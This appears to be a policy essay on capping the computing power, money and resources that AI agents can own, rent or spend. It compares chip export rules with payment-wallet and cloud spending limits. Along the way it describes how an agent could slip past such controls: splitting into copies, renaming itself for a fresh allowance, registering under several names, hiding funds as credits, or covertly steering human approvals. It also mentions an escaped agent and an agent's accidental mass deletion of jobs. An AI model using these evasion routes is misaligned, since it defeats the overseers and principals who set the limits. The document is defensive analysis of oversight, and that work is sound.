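In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the effect of tough enforcement depends on whether it speeds up Chinese chipmakers' expansion. Under a looser policy, in which American cloud companies handle Chinese rentals, the United States would have 5 times as much computing power as China in 2030 if Chinese chipmakers expanded slowly, and 3 times as much if they expanded quickly. Under tough enforcement, it would have 17 times as much with slow expansion and 5 times as much with fast expansion. Enforcement therefore widens the gap at any given rate of Chinese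 expansion, but if it turned slow expansion into fast expansion, the United States would have 5 times as much computing power with or without it.

Industry has defeated a broader chip rule before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules for advanced chips. After protests from companies and American allies, the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce them. The new rule formally cancels most of the January 2025 rules.

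Data centre operators may also object to the work involved. They have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or through other companies, and operators with several sites have to work out which ones count as linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule combines data centres. The firm also thinks the government's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

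One of the rule's deliberate exemptions lets a Chinese company rent any amount of computing power for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or posts to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the chips that run them can often do other AI work, so limiting the exemption to recommender systems depends on how well the supplier can see what its customer is doing.

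Another gap, as Nanos and colleagues point out, is that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. Smuggling on that scale suggests that renting was not a complete substitute for having the chips, since buyers would otherwise have had less reason to take the legal risk. Some may have wanted hardware that no foreign supplier could switch off, and others may have found smuggled chips cheaper.

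### Costs, growth and delay

Renting was common in all three cases, but good information about its price is scarce. The rent of $100 an acre in Arvin-Edison may have included part of the water subsidy, since a tenant would pay more for land that came with cheap water. LeVeen expected rents to fall once large farms lost the subsidy. Nobody can calculate how burdensome the 1902 limit was without knowing what the same land would have cost an owner.

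Television brokers paid a station a fixed fee, a share of the advertising revenue, or both. These contracts let a company at its ownership limit gain much of the benefit of owning a second station, although that station's owner kept the right to reject advertisements.

The table compares how each limit changed once people had rented around it.

| | Farmland | Broadcasting | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
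| First limit | 160 owned acres per person | A fixed number of stations | Licence needed to obtain advanced chips |
| Extent of renting | 37% of surveyed acres | All the advertising time in 22 deals over two years | About a million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026 |
| Growth of renting | No figures over time | Increasing, but no total | Projected to nearly triple in 2027 |
| What the new rule counts | Leased land above 960 acres, at a higher water price | A station above 15% of airtime or advertising | Rented computing power above about 760 H100s |
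| What it misses | One farm split into several holdings | Contracts at or below 15%, and television advertising since the repeal | Smaller rentals, recommender systems and Chinese-built data centres in the United States |

The government took 80 years to count leased land. The FCC took 15 years to reverse its decision not to count television advertising contracts, although it proposed the change in 2004. The chip rule came much faster, about four years after the United States began tightening its controls on advanced chips in October 2022, but rented computing power can also grow far more quickly than a farm.

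The cases support the part of the objection about plain ownership caps. Farmers, broadcasters and AI companies all legally gained the use of assets that the limits kept them from owning. The cases give less support to the claim that only limits on flows matter, because an attribution rule can reduce how much someone controls at one time without capping spending or hours of use.

The evidence that such rules work is weaker than the evidence that people need them. The farmland rule was easy to avoid, and the television advertising rule was under challenge in court for much of the short time it existed. The chip rule looks the most promising, but the estimate of its effect assumes strict enforcement, which has not yet happened.

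### An attribution rule for agents

Without a cap, the agent that can spend $10,000 an hour would own 5,000 processors. A cap of 1,000 owned processors reduced the number it could use by only 16 per cent, to 4,200, because it could rent another 3,200. If the cap also counted rented processors, the agent could use only 1,000, a reduction of 80 per cent.

That figure assumes the agent cannot buy finished results. If the agent spent the $8,000 an hour left after paying for its own processors on a contractor's calculations, at the equivalent of $3.00 per processor-hour, the figure would fall to 27 per cent. If the rule also covered finished results, regulators would have to decide how many processors to count for a translation or a weather forecast.

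The threshold also matters. Suppose the rule, like the FCC's, counted a supplier's processors only if the agent hired more than 15 per cent of them. The agent could hire 150 processors from each of twenty suppliers that had 1,000 each. None of these would count, so the agent would have 4,000 in total and the bite would be 20 per cent. The chip rule's threshold would not restrain this agent at all, because it could spread its 3,200 rented processors across five unlinked data centres. A regulator trying to limit agents of this size would have to count each agent's total rentals from all its suppliers.

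Adding up holdings requires deciding which agents count as one owner. An agent could divide its work among copies, each with its own small allowance, much as a farm could divide into several holdings. One solution, suggested by the GAO's proposal, is to presume that copies form a unit if they share management or money. Sharing a model should not be enough, because two unrelated companies may run identical copies, and counting those together would penalize both companies for buying from the same developer.

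Ownership limits on farms and broadcasters are easier to enforce than a limit on an AI agent's processors would be. Farmland stays in one place, and the water district that supplies it can see where the water goes. A broadcaster needs a licence, which the FCC can refuse to renew. By contrast, an agent can rent processors in several countries on the same afternoon and finish its work before anyone reads the contracts. The FCC gave radio companies two years to end advertising contracts that put them over the limit. In that time, an agent that rents by the hour could make and complete thousands of contracts, so suppliers would have to count its processors while it was using them.

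In other ways, the companies in these cases had advantages that many agents lack. A Chinese cloud company can show a supplier its accounts, pay a deposit and sign a lease for several years, whereas a new agent may have no credit. The amount Chinese companies rented is therefore good evidence of what the market will supply to a large, established customer, but it probably overstates what an unknown agent could get.

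The test of who ultimately owns a customer would also be harder to apply to some agents. It works for a subsidiary because company records can identify the parent and where it is headquartered. An agent that works for a known principal can be traced in a similar way. An agent that has escaped its developer's control has no parent company to find, so a supplier that checked only for links to restricted owners might approve it. To prevent that, the supplier would have to refuse any customer whose owner it could not identify.

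## Limits on spending and use

Limits on flows, such as spending and use, have gaps too, though they are the only limits to which the objection from renting does not apply. The objection also does not account for money, which an agent can hold and then use to rent resources within minutes.

### What a cap on money does

An agent's spending over any period depends on what it started with, what came in and what it has left:

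spending = opening balance + income + borrowing − closing balance

This is an accounting identity, so it is true of every agent. A cap on the balance limits how much the agent can start with, but not its income.

An agent that may hold at most $1,000 and cannot borrow can rent about 365 processor-hours at once, enough to run 91 processors for four hours. This assumes a price of $2.74 an hour, the price of completed H100 rentals in October 2026. If the agent earns $1,000 a day, it can spend $365,000 over a year, enough to run about 15 processors continuously at the same price.

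Without the cap, the agent could have saved all year and then rented about 33,000 processors for one afternoon, if suppliers had that many. The cap cuts the number of processors the agent can rent at once by more than 99 per cent but does not reduce its steady use, so it matters only for plans that depend on a sudden burst of computing.

An agent can store money in forms that a simple balance check would miss. It could buy $1,000 of cloud credits every day and hold $365,000 worth by the end of the year. It could also let customers delay payment, then collect everything they owe on the day of a large hire. A cap on money therefore has to count prepaid credits and unpaid invoices too.

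*Self-Sovereign Agent* calls an agent self-funding when its expected revenue covers its running costs, including model calls, rented machines, fees and failed attempts. Such an agent can grow without a large balance, but it needs a reserve for bad weeks. An agent that costs $1,000 a day to run could survive a month without income on $30,000 in savings, but only one day under a $1,000 cap. The cap therefore makes the agent more fragile without limiting its size. The paper finds that long-term self-funding is still unproven, partly because most tests give agents one isolated task at a time and many websites ban automated accounts.

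A spending limit below $1,000 a day would force this agent to shrink if someone else controls its payments. If the agent controls its own wallet, there may be no one who can refuse a payment.

### Spending limits in payment systems

Companies that handle payments for agents now offer several kinds of spending limit. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes payment cards that a business can give to its agents. One example card allows up to $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month. The business can restrict the card to certain kinds of seller, such as airlines and hotels, and can have its own software approve or refuse each purchase. If the software does not respond within two seconds, the card's standing rules determine whether the purchase goes through.

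The final charge can still exceed the approved amount. In another of Stripe's examples, a seller gets approval for $75 and then charges $92, and the business has to dispute the extra $17.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sets the limit on a session instead of a card. In an example from AWS's *Create a payment session*, an agent may spend $100 within 60 minutes, and the system refuses any payment after the money or the time runs out. An agent that could open a new session every hour could spend $2,400 a day, so the session limit restricts daily spending only if someone else controls how many sessions the agent gets.

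Circle, which provides wallets for the digital dollar USDC, requires anyone who customizes the transfer limits to set all four: per transaction, per day, per week and per month. If the owner sets none, the agent can move only 100 USDC a month. Circle emails a code to confirm each change, but this safeguard would fail if the agent could read that mailbox.

The effect of a daily limit also depends on how the system measures a day. If a $1,000 limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. Cobo, another wallet company, prevents this with a rolling window that counts spending in the 24 hours before each payment. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* also uses a rolling window, and requires two-factor approval when a payment would exceed the limit.

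Cobo can hold any payment above a chosen threshold until the owner reviews it. The right threshold depends on how much attention the owner can spare. If an agent makes 200 purchases a day and each takes a minute to review, approving them all takes more than three hours. A threshold of $50 might remove nearly all of that work, but the agent could then split a $500 purchase into eleven payments that each fall below it. Fireblocks, which also provides wallets, therefore recommends combining an approval threshold with a cap per transaction and an hourly or daily ceiling. It warns that checking whether a wallet has enough money "is not a spending limit", because a well-funded wallet pays whatever the seller charges.

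Consumer products have begun to require approval less often. When Stripe first let agents pay through Link, its consumer wallet, a person had to review every request, according to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. Link now also lets users approve a budget and leave the purchases to the agent, according to its *Give your agent a wallet you control*.

### Spending limits in cloud accounts

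Cloud budgets traditionally warned managers about high spending but did not stop it, according to Google Cloud. Some companies built their own controls, which could involve drastic steps such as removing the payment method from an account.

Google's newer caps do stop spending, but only for some services. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says each cap covers one service within one project, and only four services are eligible, including the interface for calling Google's Gemini models. When estimated spending passes the cap, Google pauses new use of that service until the next month or until someone lifts the cap. Machines and storage the customer already rents keep running and adding charges, so the cap could stop an agent from buying more model calls but leave a thousand rented processors switched on.

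Google estimates spending from list prices, before discounts and credits, so a customer with a 40 per cent discount would reach a $1,000 cap after spending $600. But the method helps anyone trying to limit an agent's power, because use paid for with free credits still counts towards the cap.

AWS is releasing a broader spending limit to a small number of customers. When a project reaches its monthly limit, AWS stops all its resources but preserves the data for 90 days. Customers can also have AWS block new resources about seven days before the project would reach the limit, pause idle ones about five days before, and stop the most expensive ones about four days before. AWS considers reaching the limit disruptive, so it requires the limit to be at least $20 or a cautious estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is greater.

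Few of these limits are exact. OpenAI's *Spend limits* says that recorded spending can slightly exceed a hard limit because enforcement is not instantaneous. Google bills customers for any overrun. With a five-minute delay, an agent that spends $40 an hour would overrun by about $3, while one that spends $10,000 an hour would overrun by about $830.

A limit can also be much looser than its name suggests. Stripe Projects is a tool that lets coding agents set up services from more than 60 suppliers. Its "global" spending limit applies to each supplier separately, so a $100 limit allows $6,000 of spending across 60 suppliers. To limit the total, the customer has to set a limit for each supplier so that together they add up to the intended budget.

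### Resources that cost nothing

Spending limits don't stop an agent from adding free services. According to Stripe's *projects billing*, customers don't have to add a payment method until they set up a paid plan. One of the free services is a Prisma database that allows 200,000 operations and two gigabytes of storage per billing period. One of these databases gives an agent very little power, but a thousand would allow 200 million operations per billing period.

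Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that a resource's price is a poor guide to what an agent can do with it. In one example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated machine that can only read data. The order, payment and delivery all pass their checks, but the machine comes with an administrator's credentials and access to outside networks, so the agent can do far more than its principal intended.

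Another of the paper's examples involves no money. A rule allows an agent one active worker, meaning another program that carries out tasks for it. The agent signs up under four names and gets four free workers. Each sign-up looks acceptable by itself.

Refunds create a similar gap. If an agent buys access to a service and then gets a refund, its net spending is zero, but its login may still work. A budget that adds the refund back lets the agent buy something else while keeping the first service.

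Harmless resources can become risky in combination. A principal may let an agent read confidential files or publish on the internet, but not both, because the agent could then leak the files. Zhu and Wang therefore propose checking everything the agent would hold after an acquisition. Their system quarantines each new resource, finds out from the supplier what it can actually do, and releases it only if everything the agent would then hold stays within the rules. Limits apply to the total across all the names that one controller uses.

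The system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events in the main test and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, so the result mainly confirms that the system applies its rules correctly. The system works only if every acquisition passes through it and the supplier's information is genuine. An agent that received a password in a private message, for example, could avoid the check.

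This proposal is much closer to an ownership cap than to a spending limit, because it limits what an agent can hold at one time. However, it counts access rather than legal title, so it also covers rented and borrowed resources.

### Computing power that agents allocate at their own discretion

Agents that work inside an AI company may use huge amounts of computing power without owning, renting or paying for it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, examines how such companies are delegating AI research to their own agents. It cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026.

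If each of 30,000 agents could start experiments using up to ten processor-hours a day without asking anyone, together they could use 300,000 processor-hours a day, the output of 12,500 processors running continuously. Renting that much at $2.74 an hour would cost about $822,000 a day, but none of this use would show up in an audit of the agents' property and payments.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how much computing power an agent can allocate to experiments at its own discretion, along with its access to training runs and evaluations. They would measure this for single agents and for groups that can coordinate. An agent that can run larger experiments and start more helpers without approval could do more damage if its goals differed from the company's. For example, it might use the company's computing power to improve its own hacking skills.

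The measure is based on what agents may use, not what they have used so far. An agent that may use 1,000 processor-hours a day but normally uses 50 could suddenly increase its use twentyfold without breaking a rule. Records of past use would not reveal this possibility.

An agent may still control a decision that requires a person's approval. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86 per cent of the time. If employees approve agents' requests that readily, agents may effectively control much more computing power than they can use without asking. The report suggests testing this by having agents submit deliberately flawed proposals for the most consequential decisions and counting how many of the proposals people reject.

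A company could turn the measure into a usage limit by capping the processor-hours each group of agents may allocate. A spending limit could work only if the company charged its agents an internal price for computing power.

### Credit and changing prices

An agent with credit can use resources now and pay for them later. Suppose it has a spending limit of $500 a day, and a supplier lets it hire 10,000 processor-hours today for $27,400. If the supplier accepts $500 a day, the agent can pay off the debt in 55 days without exceeding the limit, but it uses 55 days' worth of computing power on the first day.

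A spending limit can prevent this by counting the full price when the agent makes the commitment. Similarly, when an agent authorizes another party to withdraw money from its wallet, Circle immediately counts the whole authorized amount against the limit. But Circle's limits do not cancel earlier authorizations, which the other party can still use without passing Circle's checks. Someone who sets a new limit on an old wallet therefore has to cancel those authorizations separately.

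Even prepaid systems can extend a little credit. OpenAI notes that requests in progress may finish after a workspace reaches its limit, leaving a small negative balance.

Price changes also alter how much computing a spending limit allows. When one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour in the winter of 2025–26, the use allowed by a limit of $1,000 a day fell by 28 per cent, from about 588 processor-hours to 426. If rents instead fell by 40 per cent a year, as H100 rents once did, the same limit would allow 4.6 times as many processor-hours after three years.

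A regulator could adjust the spending limit using a rent index, but the indices gave widely different figures for how fast B200 rents rose in 2026. A usage limit in processor-hours avoids the problem of changing prices. Under either limit, faster processors would let the agent do more with each hour.

### Substitutes and copies

A usage limit restricts only the resource it measures. An agent with $1,000 a day and a limit of 100 processor-hours would spend $274 on processors and have $726 left. At $5 per million tokens, it could buy about 145 million tokens of model calls, which run on processors that someone else rents or owns. It could instead hire people or pay a contractor for finished calculations.

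The limit could count model calls as processor time, but the agent's supplier would have to reveal how much each call used. Different processors also do different amounts of work in an hour. The American chip rule accounts for this by adding up the chips' calculating speeds. No similar unit exists for comparing an hour of computing with an hour of a lawyer's time, so a usage limit for a general-purpose agent would need either many separate caps or a common measure such as money.

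Some harmful actions use hardly any resources. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026), a talk by an Anthropic engineer, describes an agent that was supposed to delete unneeded computing jobs. One of its filters failed, and it deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. The deletions required almost no money or processor time.

Malhotra estimated that a limit on the number of deletions would have stopped the agent after a few tens of jobs. A neighbouring team later introduced an hourly limit. Unlike a permanent ban, it lets an agent continue routine cleaning without asking for help. Only a person can override the limit.

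Malhotra also explains that if a system trusts callers to identify themselves, an agent that has used up its allowance can get another by changing its name. Malhotra recommends sending every request through a separate program that supplies the agent's identity. Any jobs the agent starts then inherit that identity, so their use can count towards the same limit.

A usage limit works within one company's systems, but an agent may rent from many suppliers. If a law allowed each agent 500 processor-hours a day, ten copies with accounts at ten suppliers could use 5,000 unless the suppliers shared their records. A usage limit therefore needs an attribution rule for copies as much as an ownership cap does.

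### Training a model and keeping the weights

Suppose an agent rents a thousand H100 processors for 30 days to train an AI model. At $2.74 per processor-hour, the 720,000 processor-hours cost about $1.97 million. The agent then returns the processors and keeps only the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

The next day the agent rents nothing, so it uses no processors, and it owns none. But it still has the model, and if the weights take up 200 gigabytes, storing them costs only $4.60 a month at Amazon's 2025 list price.

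The model may let the agent do more with the same resources, which would make a limit on those resources less restrictive. Suppose the agent can now do in one processor-hour what used to take five. It could then stay within a limit of 1,000 processor-hours a day and do as much work as a limit of 5,000 allowed before.

A usage limit of 2,400 processor-hours a day would have stretched the training from 30 days to 300. That delay could be useful, especially if the model became outdated before the agent finished it. But the limit only controls how fast an agent can accumulate such products and doesn't restrict how many it can keep.

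How much this matters depends on how long the products stay useful. Suppose the agent spends $1 million a year on training, and each model is initially worth what it cost but loses half its value every year. After each year's training, the agent's collection would be worth $1 million, then $1.5 million, then $1.75 million, but never more than $2 million. A limit on spending therefore indirectly limits the value of products that age quickly. A customer database or well-tested software may last much longer, and an agent could keep accumulating these for many years.

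An ownership cap can cover model weights, but it would be hard to enforce because weights are easy to copy, and an inspector could find a warehouse full of processors far more easily than a copied file. A limit on the total computing power used to train any one model might be more practical, though it would have to include the computing power used at every stage of training and from every supplier.

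A spending control can also accidentally destroy a lasting product. AWS can stop a project's most expensive services a few days before the project reaches its spending limit. If one of them is reserved capacity for running a customized AI model, AWS deletes both that capacity and the model's weights. The original training data remain, but the customer has to pay to train the model again. Customers can avoid this risk by leaving the control off, which is the default.

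### Four limits on one agent

Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a day, has saved $60,000, and cannot borrow. Its savings are enough to buy two processors at $30,000 each. Renting costs $2.74 per processor-hour, and the user cost is $2.00, as in the earlier examples.

With no limits, the agent can spend all its savings on a single hire of about 21,900 processor-hours, or it can buy the two processors, cover their user cost from its income, and rent more with the rest. The two processors provide 48 processor-hours a day for $96, and the remaining $904 rents another 330, for a total of 378.

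The table compares four limits. All amounts are in processor-hours, and steady use is what the agent can afford from its income alone.

| Limit | Largest single hire | Steady use per day | What it stops | Main cost to useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21,900 | 378 | Nothing | None |
| No owned processors, money not counted | 21,900 | 365 | Buying or stockpiling processors | About $36 a day in higher costs |
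| No owned processors, at most $1,000 in money | 365 | 365 | Large sudden purchases and hires | No reserves, deposits or large payments |
| Spending limit of $500 a day | 182 | 182 | All spending above $500 a day | Stops urgent or expensive jobs |
| Usage limit of 182 processor-hours a day | 182 | 182 | Further use of processors, even free ones | Stops large calculations even when processors are cheap |

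The cap that does not count money reduces this agent's steady use by only about 3 per cent and leaves its largest hire unchanged. It therefore also restricts useful work less than the other limits do.

Counting money toward the cap reduces the largest hire by 98 per cent without reducing steady use any further. But much useful work involves uneven payments. If customers paid the agent $7,000 once a week instead of $1,000 a day, it would exceed the cap on every payday. The agent would have to refuse the money, hand it to its principal or spend it immediately. It could not save for a refund, a tax bill or the deposit on a cheaper one-year contract.

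The spending limit halves the agent's usable income. It also blocks single purchases that would be reasonable if their cost were spread over a longer period. Kernel, a supplier that agents can use through Stripe Projects, says the default limit is often $50 a month, while its Start-Up plan costs $200. An agent that needed the plan would have to ask for a higher limit, even if the plan saved its principal more than $200.

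At today's rent, the spending limit and the usage limit both allow about 182 processor-hours a day. If the rent halved, the spending limit would allow about 365, while the usage limit would stay at 182. If someone gave the agent 10,000 free processor-hours, only the usage limit would stop it from using them all at once. But the usage limit leaves the agent with about $500 a day, enough to buy 100 million tokens of model calls.

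These limits delay work that yields a lasting product, such as training a model. Suppose the agent needs 20,000 processor-hours to adapt an existing model to its work. If the cap does not count money, the agent can do this with a single hire. If the cap counts money, the training takes about 55 days, and under either flow limit it takes about 110. The agent ends up with the same weights under all four designs, unless the cap on assets also covers models.

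The limits that prevent a harmful burst of computing also prevent a useful one. If a client urgently needs a calculation that takes 10,000 processor-hours, the agent can accept the job only under the cap that does not count money. The other caps would require an exception. A person could check the job and then approve the extra $27,400, but this works well only if urgent jobs are rare.

A cap on how much money an agent may hold can also limit the damage when a spending limit fails. Suppose a software error switches off a $500 daily limit for an hour. An agent with $60,000 in its wallet could spend all of it before anyone noticed, while an agent capped at $1,000 could spend little more than that.
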